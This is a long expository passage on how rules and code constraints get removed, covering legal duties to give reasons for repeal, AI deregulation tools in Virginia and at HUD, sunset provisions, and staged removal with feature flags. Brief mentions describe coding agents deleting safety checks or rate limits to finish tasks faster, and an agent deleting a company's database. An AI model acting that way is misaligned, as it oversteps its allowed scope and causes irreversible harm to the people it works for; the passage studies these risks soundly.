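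The two sides also had different comments, which could have affected the result. For four of the pairs, Trivedi and Schmitt therefore evened out the comments, stripped suppression markers and TODO-style tags from both sides, and reran the tasks five times. Two of these pairs had differed in their markers but hardly in their other comments. In one, the cleaner side used 29.0% fewer tokens before the change and 30.6% fewer after it, and in the other, it used 5.2% more before and 3.0% more after. Trivedi and Schmitt concluded that the markers had a negligible effect on how the agent worked.

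This finding concerns effort, not the safety of edits. An agent that deletes a check along with its `noqa` marker may use no more tokens than one that leaves both alone. Comparing the two sides of a pair would also miss any effect that markers had equally on both. The comments that Trivedi and Schmitt removed were mostly redundant, such as section banners and paraphrases of the next line, so the result provides little evidence about comments that explain a constraint.

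Better evidence that reasons help comes from instruction files. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents pruned these files from 11 real projects, with or without comments giving the reason for each instruction. The researchers had reconstructed the comments afterwards. Agents with the comments cut more text, yet their pruned files scored higher for satisfaction (44.2 against 37.6) when two AI judges assessed 680 pairs of tasks and instructions. Knowing the reasons seems to have helped the agents drop instructions that no longer mattered and keep those that did. A person or agent removing a constraint faces the same decision, but the experiment ran only once and concerned written instructions, which may be easier to judge than code.

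Published experiments that directly test whether agents heed warning comments in code are hard to find. Such an experiment could use pairs of repositories like those of Trivedi and Schmitt. Researchers could give an agent a task that it can finish fastest by deleting a rate limit, and vary only the comment above the limit: none, a bare "do not change", a reason with a removal condition, or a reason that is no longer true. A hidden test could then check what the agent did to the limit. The outdated reason would help identify cases where the agent keeps a limit it should have removed.

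## Purpose clauses and the duty to give reasons for repealing a rule

US federal agencies must usually give reasons when they issue a rule, and so must the European Union (EU) when it legislates. US agencies must also give reasons when they repeal a rule, and a court can restore the rule if the reasons are poor. No law requires an engineer to add a comment explaining a rate limit, and few software teams require comparable reasons for deleting a line of code.

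### Where the law records its purposes

Many statutes include a purpose clause, which sets out their aims. Under its purpose clause, the US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 is meant to reduce "traffic accidents and deaths and injuries to persons resulting from traffic accidents". The US Supreme Court quoted this clause in a 1983 case about seat belts.

This clause covers both preventing crashes and protecting people during them, so the government can set standards for brakes and for seat belts. A standard that only shielded American carmakers from imports would fall outside it. The clause also affects how standards are set, because the Act tells the Secretary of Transportation to consider how far each one contributes to these purposes. But it does not specify how much to spend to save a life, which devices to require, or how far to push drivers who dislike wearing belts.

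Under the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. 553(c)), a federal agency that makes a rule after public comment must include a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The Act counts repealing a rule as rule-making, so a repeal needs a statement too. Agencies print these statements in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Code of Federal Regulations leaves them out but cites the issue of the Register, so a reader has to follow the citation to find the reasons, much as a programmer goes from `git blame` to a commit message.

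Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state their reasons. Legislators do so in recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the first article. The General Data Protection Regulation has 173 recitals and 99 articles. The EU's courts can annul an act that lacks adequate reasons, although for a general law they accept a description of its broad aims and the situation that led to it. Recitals aren't legally binding by themselves. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that nobody can use a recital to justify departing from an article or interpreting it contrary to its wording.

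The duty to give reasons in Article 296 applies to the EU's legislature as well as its officials, and it covers acts that repeal earlier ones. The US Congress has no such general duty and can repeal a statute without giving a reason.

### What a stated purpose leaves out

Laws often have purposes that conflict. Article 39 of the same EU treaty gives the common agricultural policy five objectives, including a fair standard of living for farmers and reasonable prices for consumers. An official could cite these objectives to justify either keeping a minimum price for milk to protect farmers' incomes or scrapping it to lower shoppers' bills.

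A purpose clause also doesn't show how far the legislature decided to pursue its purpose. In the early 1970s, US rules allowed carmakers to fit an ignition interlock, which prevented a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated interlocks, and in 1974 Congress banned any standard that required or permitted them, even though they served the purpose of the 1966 Act very well. Someone who had read only the purpose clause would have expected Congress to support them. Congress wrote this limit into the Act, but when one side gives up a demand during negotiations, the only sign of it in the statute may be the absence of a clause.

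Some statements of purpose are mainly for show, since a popular aim is easy to state if nobody has to comply with it. Titles have the same problem. For example, the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, expected the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to have a negligible effect on inflation in its first two years.

Textualists, who think judges should follow the meaning of the enacted words, emphasize such compromises. On their view, a statute shows how far a majority was willing to go, and a judge who extends it to better serve its purpose gives one side something it failed to win. Purposivists, who read a law in light of its aims, reply that words are often unclear or absurd without a purpose. Read literally, a by-law that bans parking near a hydrant would also ban a fire engine from stopping there to use it. Most textualists would avoid that result too, but by appealing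 to context and ordinary usage.

Textualists and purposivists disagree less about purpose clauses than about speeches or committee reports, because the legislature voted for the clause. Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist judge, and Bryan Garner accept in *Reading Law* (2012) that a purpose clause can help show what a statute means. In any case, the textualist objection concerns how to apply a rule that stays in force. An official deciding whether to repeal the hydrant by-law already knows what it forbids and needs to know what would happen without it.

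### The seat-belt rule that an agency repealed too quickly

In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets standards under the 1966 Act, ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints between model years 1982 and 1984. These protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, which are attached to the door and close around the occupant. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. It expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%.

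By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could permanently detach most of these belts. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer count on a significant rise in belt use. It thought the cost of about $1 billion was unreasonable for such uncertain benefits, and worried that an expensive failure would turn the public against safety rules. It therefore rescinded the requirement.

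NHTSA had done much of what Chesterton asks. It knew why the rule existed and had evidence that one of the rule's assumptions had failed. Insurers challenged the decision, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Court ruled against NHTSA.

NHTSA's main mistake was to ignore the obvious alternative of requiring airbags in every car. It had found in 1977 that airbags worked, so it could have required them if carmakers were now defeating the rule's purpose by fitting detachable belts. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have discussed this option in its explanation. The limit of 48 in the payment case is a similar alternative.

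Five justices also thought NHTSA had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so it would protect people who forget to buckle up. The other four thought NHTSA had explained its decision well enough. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for them that a change of administration is a "perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits, within the limits Congress has set.

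The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that repealing a rule has to pass the same test as making one, because an agency that repeals a rule is reversing its own earlier judgement about how best to carry out the law. The agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The Court rejected the carmakers' argument that courts should review a repeal as lightly as a refusal to make a rule.

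*The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) lists the four failings that the Court said would normally make an agency's decision unlawful. The agency may have relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, explained its decision in a way that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgement.

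After the ruling, NHTSA could reconsider, keep the rule or amend it, and the Court accepted that agencies don't make rules "to last forever". In 1984 the Department of Transportation issued a new requirement for passive restraints, which it would drop if enough states required people to wear seat belts.

### How much an agency must explain when it changes its mind

The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single swear word in a live broadcast, then decided that even one could be indecent. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the stricter policy by five votes to four. It held that an agency must show it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove the new policy is better than the old. The agency must explain more when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people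 have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court set aside, by five votes to four, the department's decision to end a programme known as DACA. Since 2012, DACA had let people who came to the US as children without legal status apply for a renewable two-year protection from deportation, along with permission to work. About 700,000 people had this protection. The department ended the programme in 2017 after the Attorney General advised that it was unlawful. The legal objection was mainly to the benefits that came with protection, such as work permits. The Court faulted the department for not considering whether to keep the protection without those benefits, and for not considering that people had relied on the programme when they enrolled in degrees, started businesses and bought homes.

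The department could still have ended the programme after weighing these interests and finding others more important. But an agency must investigate reliance on a rule as well as the rule's original purpose, because people may have built plans around it for reasons its drafters never considered. The same problem arises in software when another team's program comes to depend on a limit that an engineer set for an unrelated reason.

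Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, notes that the Court still applies these duties. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a dispute over e-cigarettes, it unanimously used the test for changes of position, though it found that the agency had not unlawfully changed course. But he thinks the current Court could weaken the duties, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a concise statement and a decision that isn't arbitrary. In 1935 the Court upheld a rule because the agency's lawyers could suggest a plausible justification, without requiring any findings or evidence.

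Pierce hopes the Court won't go back to that. He argues that if each new president could reverse the last one's policies without evidence, the country would swing between extremes every four to eight years. He also wants the duty to cover the president's own orders. It may not cover them now, because the Court does not treat the president as an agency.

### Virginia's pilot

The same duty makes repeal slow, and governments have begun to use AI to speed it up. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51 Launching First-in-the-Nation Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced a pilot of an AI tool that scans all of Virginia's regulations and guidance documents. The tool flags conflicts with statutes, redundant passages and wording that an agency could simplify.

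The AI tool can also compare Virginia's rules with those of other states. In Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to 'supercharge' streamlining regulatory requirements*, Reeve Bull, who ran the state's Office of Regulatory Management, gives the example of barbers, who need 1,000 hours of training in Virginia but might need only 800 elsewhere. Bull says agency staff would decide whether to change anything. The comparison can show them that another state requires fewer hours, but they still have to find out why Virginia chose the higher number and whether the other state has had problems.

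The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) claims that agencies had streamlined 35.70% of 335,511 requirements by January 2026 and cut 49.69% of the words in guidance documents. Most of this happened before Youngkin announced the pilot, when the figures were already 26.8% and 47.9%. The office doesn't say how much the tool contributed to the later cuts. It attributes the reduction in guidance almost entirely to dropping whole documents, whereas the tool mostly suggested shortening them.

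An agency can streamline a requirement without repealing it. The state's housing department judged 98.5% of its 161,262 requirements critical to public health, safety and welfare, so it estimated savings instead. It calculated that changes to the building code saved $24,102 on a new house, divided this by the $93,870 that regulation is thought to add to the price, and claimed a 25.7% reduction. The department accounts for about 40% of the statewide total. The office's figures also don't show how many of the requirements that agencies removed were already obsolete.

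The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management found that incomplete records made the tool less reliable. Each section of the state's code cites at least one authorising statute, but often omits others and almost never cites federal law. The tool then has to search all of Virginia and federal law for a legal basis, which is slow and tends to produce false positives. For example, if a federal law requires an inspection but the state rule doesn't cite that law, the inspection may look like the agency's own addition. The office recommends that agencies add full citations, which would also help human reviewers.

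Youngkin's successor as Governor of Virginia, Abigail Spanberger, ended the pilot's mandate with *Executive Order 17 (2026) Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 1 July 2026 and rescinds both Youngkin's order and all guidance on the pilot. The order gives no reasons for the rescission, so a later governor who wants to revive the pilot will have to look elsewhere for the objections to it. Agencies must still review each regulation every four years and ask whether anyone still needs it, but they no longer have to use AI.

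### The federal deregulation tool

The federal project was much larger. In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. According to beSpacific's summary of the report, *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, DOGE planned to have an AI tool examine about 200,000 federal regulations and expected to eliminate half of them by January 2026. DOGE claimed that the tool had already completed decisions on 1,083 sections at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, which is more than 100 sections per working day.

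A decision on a spreadsheet does not repeal a rule, although The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* describes these sections as deleted. One HUD employee told the Post that the tool made mistakes, in places misreading the wording and wrongly reporting that a regulation went beyond its statute. According to The Independent's *DOGE plans to use AI to identify 50% of 200,000 federal regulations* (2025), the White House and HUD called the work preliminary, and an administration spokesperson praised the DOGE experts as "the best and brightest in the business".

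HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), which the advocacy group Democracy Forward later obtained, contains a guide for reviewers and slides that show how the process was supposed to work. The tool gives each section of a regulation a row in a spreadsheet and marks whether a statute requires that section. Staff then agree or disagree with the tool's answer, or exclude the section from the process, and lawyers check the results. The software drafts the repeal notice, groups public comments by argument, and drafts the final rule.

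The guide tells staff that elimination is "the default case". Staff who want to keep a section the tool marked for elimination should write about three or four sentences explaining why it is essential. Staff who want to eliminate a section the tool would keep need about one sentence, and a reviewer who agrees with an elimination doesn't have to write anything.

The argument for this default is reasonable. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management complains that agencies used to skip their four-year reviews or approve every rule without real analysis, which is how obsolete constraints survive. Making staff defend each rule forces them to think about it. But a busy reviewer with hundreds of rows can finish fastest by accepting the default, and a rule whose purpose nobody remembers will be the hardest to defend in three sentences.

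By 2026 it was still unclear whether HUD had repealed anything on the tool's advice. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports that HUD did not answer questions about the tool and does not include it in its public list of AI uses. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* reports that another agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs, released records confirming that it used AI in repealing guidance documents.

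### What a machine-drafted repeal must contain

No rule requires a person to draft a repeal notice, and courts judge the reasons in it regardless of who or what drafted them. The table compares what the case law requires with what the HUD materials provide for.

| What the repeal needs | Source of the requirement | Provision in HUD's process |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The agency's statute | The model receives the text of the statutes that each section cites |
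| An account of the earlier policy and why it is changing | *State Farm* and *Fox* | The listed inputs do not include the rule's original statement of basis and purpose |
| Evidence for the change | *State Farm* | The listed inputs are all statutory text, though drafts include a basic economic estimate |
| Alternatives to full repeal | *State Farm* and *Regents* | The tool suggests partial deletions, but a substantive rewrite is a "last resort" |
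| Effects on people who relied on the rule | *Fox* and *Regents* | None of the nine criteria covers reliance |
| Answers to well-supported criticism | Appeal court rulings on public comments | The tool groups the arguments, and staff select which go into the final rule |

The tool mainly checks whether a statute requires the section. That is a poor test for repeal, because agencies make many rules that Congress allows but doesn't require. The passive restraint rule was one of them. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to infer that Congress had demanded passive restraints, so a tool using this test might well have marked the rule for elimination. The repeal was still unlawful, because NHTSA had not addressed the airbag option.

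Three of the tool's nine criteria concern economic effects, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits. A model can't determine that from the text of a statute. It would need the original estimate, data on what has happened since, and some idea of what firms and the public would do without the rule. If it writes a confident paragraph about costs without any of these, the agency's explanation will have no evidence behind it.

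An AI system could help collect this material. For the passive restraint rule, it could have followed the citation to the 1977 notice, listed the reasons given there, and compared each with the facts in 1981. It would have found that the assumption about carmakers' choices had proved wrong, but that the finding that airbags worked still held. A draft based on that comparison would at least have raised the question of whether to require airbags. Staff could then have decided, and would have had to explain their decision.

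The agency also has to believe the reasons it publishes. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the government's attempt to add a citizenship question to the census. The department said it wanted the data to help enforce voting rights law, but the records showed that officials had decided to add the question first and looked for a reason later. The Court held by five votes to four that it need not accept a contrived explanation. A tool that starts from the decision to repeal a rule and then drafts the justification could easily produce the same kind of record, even if every sentence in the notice is true. To avoid this, the official who signs the repeal has to weigh the evidence before the tool writes the final explanation, and keep a dated note of what persuaded them.

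## Rules that expire unless renewed

A US agency that repeals a rule has to explain why, but it can usually keep one for decades without explaining anything. Under a sunset provision, a rule expires on a set date, so anyone who wants to keep it has to make the case for it before then.

### How a sunset provision works

Suppose a city's by-law against parking near hydrants ends with the words "This by-law expires on 1 January 2030 unless the council renews it." During 2029, the fire service reports how often parked cars have blocked hydrants, and shopkeepers complain about lost trade. If the council then votes against renewal, or doesn't vote, the ban ends.

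A review clause would instead require the council to review the by-law by 1 January 2030 and publish its findings. If the council forgets, it has broken its duty, but the ban stays. Since 2015, UK ministers have generally had to include a review clause when they make secondary legislation (detailed law made under an Act of Parliament) that regulates business.

| Type of rule | If nobody acts | Mistake that inaction can cause |
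|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | It stays in force | Wrongful retention |
| Rule with a review clause | It stays in force, though officials have missed a duty | Wrongful retention |
| Rule with a sunset provision | It expires | Wrongful removal |

A sunset provision also changes who gains from deadlock. A bill usually needs the agreement of several committees and two chambers to pass, so a single powerful opponent can often stop it. This helps supporters of an ordinary law block its repeal, but it lets opponents of an expiring law end it by blocking renewal, without winning a vote against it.

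The standard account of laws with an end date is *Temporary Legislation* (2007), by the American legal scholar Jacob Gersen. Gersen points out that these laws have a long history and make up a significant part of the US Congress's work. He considers them most valuable when legislators face a newly recognised risk, because legislators can act early and correct the law once they know more. Kysar replies in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that expiry dates don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

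### The Texas record

Texas has put expiry dates on state agencies since 1977. An agency's date is usually 12 years after its last review. Before that date, the Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, examines the agency and recommends changes. The legislature then passes a bill to continue the agency or lets it expire.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 while transferring or merging their work. The commission doesn't report how many were continued, but if each abolition followed one review, about 7% of reviews ended an agency or programme outright, 9% moved its work elsewhere, and 84% left it in place. Some agencies have been reviewed several times, so these aren't shares of all Texas agencies.

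The low rate of abolition could mean that most agencies are needed or that legislators renew them out of habit. But the reviews do change the law. An expiring agency needs a bill to survive, and legislators can use that bill to remove individual rules. The legislature has adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001. After a review in 2018–19 found alcohol laws that had hardly changed since 1935, Texas cut its types of alcohol licence and permit from 75 to 36. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, it also dropped 68 types of licence, registration and permit in other fields, held by more than 100,000 people and businesses.

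The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission also claims a return of $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985, a figure based partly on forecasts. For 2025 it expects net savings of about $135 million over five years, but its staff expect more than $147 million from one change, placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes sooner. On those figures, the other changes together cost more than they save.

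Even when an agency expires, the rules it enforced may survive. In 2025 the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, but a separate law moved the lottery and charitable bingo to another department.

### Whether the reviews are real

In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Israeli law professor Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports that temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all new laws in the first Knesset (Israel's parliament) to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws he studied had expired, although scholars commonly assume that legislators renew such laws forever. But his findings cast doubt on the idea that temporary laws bring careful testing and better regulation.

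Both findings can be true, because many temporary laws expire when the need for them ends, whether or not anybody has reviewed them. Israel's first temporary law, in 1949, let the Speaker exercise the president's powers while the president was abroad, so it was obviously going to expire.

Controversial laws are more likely to show whether legislators review what they renew. *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) describes a temporary Israeli provision that let security guards take their work firearms home. Ministers had extended it for five years, and campaigners said nobody had collected data on its effects. Israel has also renewed its 1948 state of emergency every year. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that Knesset members sometimes receive the data on the morning of the renewal debate. He also found members who supported a law as a temporary measure but would have opposed a permanent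 one, so an expiry date can help a weak rule pass. He thinks having approved a law once makes it easier to approve again.

His remedy is to add a review clause to the sunset provision, so that legislators have evidence as well as a deadline. The clause would specify what data the government must collect and how often it must report, and only the Knesset could extend the law.

Even good evidence may not decide a renewal vote. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply after expiry. Suppose a temporary law requires yearly bridge inspections, and the permanent law requires them every five years. A legislator who thinks every two years is best will probably renew the temporary law, because one year is closer to her preference than five. If the permanent law already required inspections every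 two years, she would let the temporary one lapse, even though her opinion of yearly inspections was the same.

The broadest test of whether expiry dates work is a study by Quandt and T. Jones covering US states from 1963 to 2022. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the study compared changes in states that adopted sunset laws with changes in other states. It separated laws that put expiry dates on agencies, laws that put them on rules, and reviews led by the executive. Quandt's summary of the results, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that expiry dates on agencies had the most consistent link with economic gains, though the size of the gains varied between states. Dates on rules helped only where legislators carried out real oversight and a rule lapsed unless they acted; otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines".

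This fits the Israeli experience, but states that adopt sunset laws may also be passing other reforms that affect growth, and such comparisons can't fully separate the effects of those reforms from the effects of the sunset laws. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for such policies.

### The British plan to let thousands of laws lapse

When the UK left the European Union, it kept most EU law in force as domestic law so that businesses and courts would not face gaps in the law. This retained EU law included rules on food safety, chemicals, aviation and paid holidays. In September 2022 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Business Secretary, introduced a bill to remove it.

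Under the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Bill, nearly all retained secondary legislation and directly applicable EU law would expire on 31 December 2023. Acts of Parliament were exempt. Ministers could save a law by making regulations before the deadline, or postpone its expiry to 23 June 2026 at the latest, ten years after the Brexit referendum. Supporters argued that departments would never review this much law without a deadline.

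Nobody had a complete list of the laws. The government published an online catalogue of about 2,400 items in June 2022, but civil servants and the National Archives kept finding more. The catalogue grew to 3,745 items by January 2023, about 4,800 by May, and more than 6,700 by early 2024, after the original deadline.

The gaps in the catalogue mattered because the bill defined the expiring laws by category. A regulation would lapse whether or not it was listed, and a minister couldn't save one that nobody knew about. Somebody might have discovered the loss only when a prosecution failed or a company stopped following a safety rule. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's estimates of costs and benefits, had already rated the bill's impact assessment not fit for purpose.

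In May 2023 Kemi Badenoch, by then the minister responsible, dropped the general expiry. She said that departments were spending their time preserving laws to avoid legal risk instead of improving them. The government replaced the expiry with a schedule of laws to be revoked. When the Act became law in June 2023, the schedule had 587 entries, many of which no longer had any practical effect. Laws not on the schedule stayed in force unless ministers later changed them.

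Naming each law in a schedule also let people object to particular entries. The Office for Environmental Protection, England's environmental watchdog, noticed that the list included the duty to prepare a national programme for controlling air pollution, and advised against revoking it. The government revoked it anyway, but after a public argument about it. Under the original bill, the duty could have lapsed without anyone mentioning it.

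The deadline gave departments a strong reason to search for laws they had lost track of, but default expiry without an inventory removes rules that nobody has examined. A company would make the same mistake if it deleted every access permission that no team had claimed by Friday. It would first need to list the permissions and confirm that the people who depend on them had seen the list.

### The US order on energy rules

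In April 2025 President Trump ordered ten US agencies and parts of agencies to put expiry dates on energy rules. Under Executive Order 14270, the White House's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, an existing rule expires one year after the agency's sunset rule takes effect, and a new rule expires within five years. Before a rule expires, the agency must invite public comments on its costs and benefits. The agency can then extend the date as often as it likes, but each time to no more than five years ahead. Amending the rule does not extend the date.

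The order applies only as far as the law allows and exempts permit systems that Congress has authorised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) used these exceptions to leave out the vast majority of the commission's rules, since most set requirements for licence holders and applicants. The commission then picked out several rules that it no longer needed, even though the order did not cover them. They included a procedure for early decisions on reactor sites, last used in the 1970s, and two kinds of hearing that nobody had used.

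The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity and gas between states. Its *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025) lists 53 rules and explains why each is outdated or unnecessary, often in one sentence. One applied only to a transition between 2003 and 2005. Another 17 concern adjustments under parts of a gas law that Congress has since repealed.

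Both commissions had been ordered to make rules expire broadly, but each listed specific rules, an approach closer to the UK's named schedule, and both changed their lists because of public comments. FERC removed the expiry date from one rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had listed its requirement that designers of new reactors assess the effects of a large aircraft hitting the reactor. It argued that the requirement's cost was no longer justified and that other rules, one of them still only proposed, covered the same risk. After objections, the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) withdrew the expiry date for the aircraft requirement and confirmed the other expiry dates.

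The Department of Energy's later attempt was less successful. In May 2026 its *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) announced expiry dates for a group of regulations. The measure covered 21 parts of the federal code, from research misconduct to nuclear waste sites, according to the National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*. One commenter objected that the department had hardly explained why these rules should expire, and that they could lapse even if it never held the promised comment periods. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July but left an identical proposal pending.

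FERC's listed rules expire on 5 December 2026 and the NRC's on 8 January 2027 unless the commissions extend them, so courts have not yet had an expired rule from either list to review. Courts may have to decide whether a sentence the agency wrote when it set the date is enough to justify a repeal a year later. A similar question arose in January 2021, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them on schedule. Santa Clara County in California and other groups sued, and the department withdrew the rule in 2022 before a court decided whether it was lawful.

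### Lobbying and uncertainty

Every renewal gives interest groups another chance to change or end a rule. Suppose a rule saves a million households $5 a year each and costs three firms $1 million each. The rule saves $5 million and costs $3 million, so it is worth keeping. But each firm will pay a lobbyist to fight renewal, while few households will spend an afternoon defending $5.

Lobbying can also keep a bad rule in force. Suppose a licence protects three firms from competitors and makes a million customers each pay slightly more. Under an ordinary law, the firms can keep this advantage quietly, but an expiry date forces them to defend it in public. Sunset provisions are therefore more likely to help against rules that benefit a few people at the expense of many than against rules that benefit many at the expense of a few.

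Legislators can also use an expiring rule or agency to bargain over something else. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a tool that gives legislatures more power over agencies. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, nearly expired while Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick pushed for unrelated bills on bathroom use and property taxes. The legislature needed a special session to keep the board going. The Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, reports that the transportation department had also needed a special session in 2009.

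*New Executive Order Seeks to Sunset Key Energy Regulations*, the law firm McCarter & English's analysis of the 2025 order, warns that uncertainty about the rules could also discourage businesses from investing in energy infrastructure. A rule that can last no more than five years at a time would have to be renewed at least seven times to cover the life of a power plant that runs for 40 years.

A known expiry date gives people notice, whereas a government may change a permanent rule at any time. But an agency repealing a permanent rule normally has to consider the people who relied on it, and automatic expiry may happen without that step. Legislators can reduce the problem by voting on renewal a year or two before the date, or by letting existing projects keep the old rule. Texas gives an abolished agency up to a year to wind up its work.

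### Which constraints suit an expiry date

Expiry works well for rules that deal with a temporary situation, such as FERC's transition rule, which should have ended in 2005. It also suits experiments whose results will be clear before the expiry date, and first responses to a new risk, where Gersen's argument is strongest.

Exceptions to constraints are even better candidates for expiry, because the constraint returns when the exception ends. If an engineer gets access to a production database for four hours and forgets about it, the normal protection returns automatically. If she needs longer, she has to ask again, which is a small inconvenience. Emergency powers work the same way unless legislators renew them by habit. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Israel first approved tracking citizens' phones for 21 days, but later extended the power for much longer.

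The payment limit is a poor candidate for automatic expiry because it could lapse during a sale. A dated TODO is safer because it only prompts a review.

Expiry is least suitable for rules that protect against rare disasters. Suppose a certain kind of accident has a 1% chance of happening each year without a safety rule. The chance of five years without one is 0.99^5, or about 95%. So even if the rule prevents every such accident, reviewers would usually find the same clean record after five years as they would have without it. The rule's costs are visible every year, so it looks like a waste of money.

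Lack of use is similarly weak evidence against a rule meant for emergencies. One of the 21 parts on the Department of Energy's list covers "extraordinary nuclear occurrences", a category of serious accident in which victims can claim compensation more easily. An unused hearing procedure may well be obsolete, but a rule about nuclear accidents may be unused only because no such accident has happened.

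Renewing a rule after a gap may not repair the harm either. A reactor designed while the aircraft requirement had lapsed could run for decades, and restoring the requirement a year later would not change its design. A review clause is safer for such rules, and the reviewers should look at near misses, engineering tests and accidents in other countries, because they will learn very little from five years without an accident.

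## Removing a constraint in stages

Staged removal first lifts a rule for a small share of cases or a short period, whereas an expiry date ends it for everybody on the same day. Engineers therefore have to decide how small to start and how long to wait before they delete the rule.

### From measuring to deleting

Suppose the online retailer's checkout rejects any order without a postcode. The version history doesn't explain this check, and the check turns away customers in Hong Kong, which has no postcodes. An engineer who wants to remove it first adds a line of code that records each rejection, to measure how often the check acts. In the conference talk *Strategic Code Deletion*, Feathers suggests a similar method for code that may be dead, in which programmers put a marker in the code and periodically check whether it has appeared in the records. The retailer's records show 30 rejected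 orders a day.

She then tells the teams that handle orders later in the process about her plan and gives them a deadline for objections. Someone in the warehouse may reply that the courier's label printer fails without a postcode, which would show that the constraint is still needed and make a trial unnecessary.

If nobody objects, she puts the check behind a feature flag, a switch that turns behaviour on or off without changing the deployed code:

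```
if not flag_on("skip_postcode_check", customer):
    reject_if_no_postcode(order)
```

The flag's setting is stored outside the program, so she can skip the check for 1% of customers, raise the share, or restore the check for everyone within minutes. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes how Uber uses flags to introduce new features. Its mobile apps fetch their settings from a central system at startup. Engineers first turn a feature on for a small group. They widen the group if all goes well and can roll the feature back if it doesn't.

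A canary release does the same with a whole new version of the software. Engineers install it on a few servers or send it to a few users before everyone else gets it. With either method, the engineer should compare the small group with everyone else over the same period. Otherwise, if deliveries fail during a postal strike, she may blame the missing check.

She might widen the trial from 1% to 10%, then 50%, then everyone, and leave the check off for some weeks before deleting it. She should delete the flag too, because otherwise somebody will later have to explain why it's there. Git makes it easy to restore the check, but she also needs a list of the orders that went through without a postcode, so that staff can contact those customers if their parcels get lost. If an agent runs the trial, its session will usually end long before the trial does, so it has to record the next step, with a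 date, where a person or a later session will find it.

### Brownouts and soft deletion

In a planned brownout, operators switch something off for a short, announced period and then restore it. For example, a company that wants to close an old reporting service might shut it down from ten to eleven on a Tuesday. Anyone who missed the announcement but depends on the service can complain while it is still easy to restore. A single brownout may not affect a payroll program that uses the service only on the last day of the month, so it helps to repeat the brownout at different times.

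Soft deletion hides data from programs but keeps it for a set period before erasing it. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes SCARF, the company's system for removing unused code and data, which combines a long brownout with backups. SCARF searches for code that refers to a type of data and counts how often live services read that data. If it finds no references or reads, it sends the responsible team a ticket and waits. It then blocks all reads and writes, so any service still using the data gets an error while the data still exists. After a further wait, SCARF deletes the data, though many of Meta's systems keep backups for a time.

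Netflix also checks marked data before deleting it and keeps a dated history of deletions alongside its recovery services, according to InfoQ (2025). A backup must be stored where the deletion can't reach it, and PocketOS's was not when an agent deleted the company's database.

### How long to wait

If the postcode check is turned off for 1% of customers, an order without a postcode gets through about every three days, so any problem with such orders should appear soon. Many constraints matter much less often, so a short trial without them shows very little.

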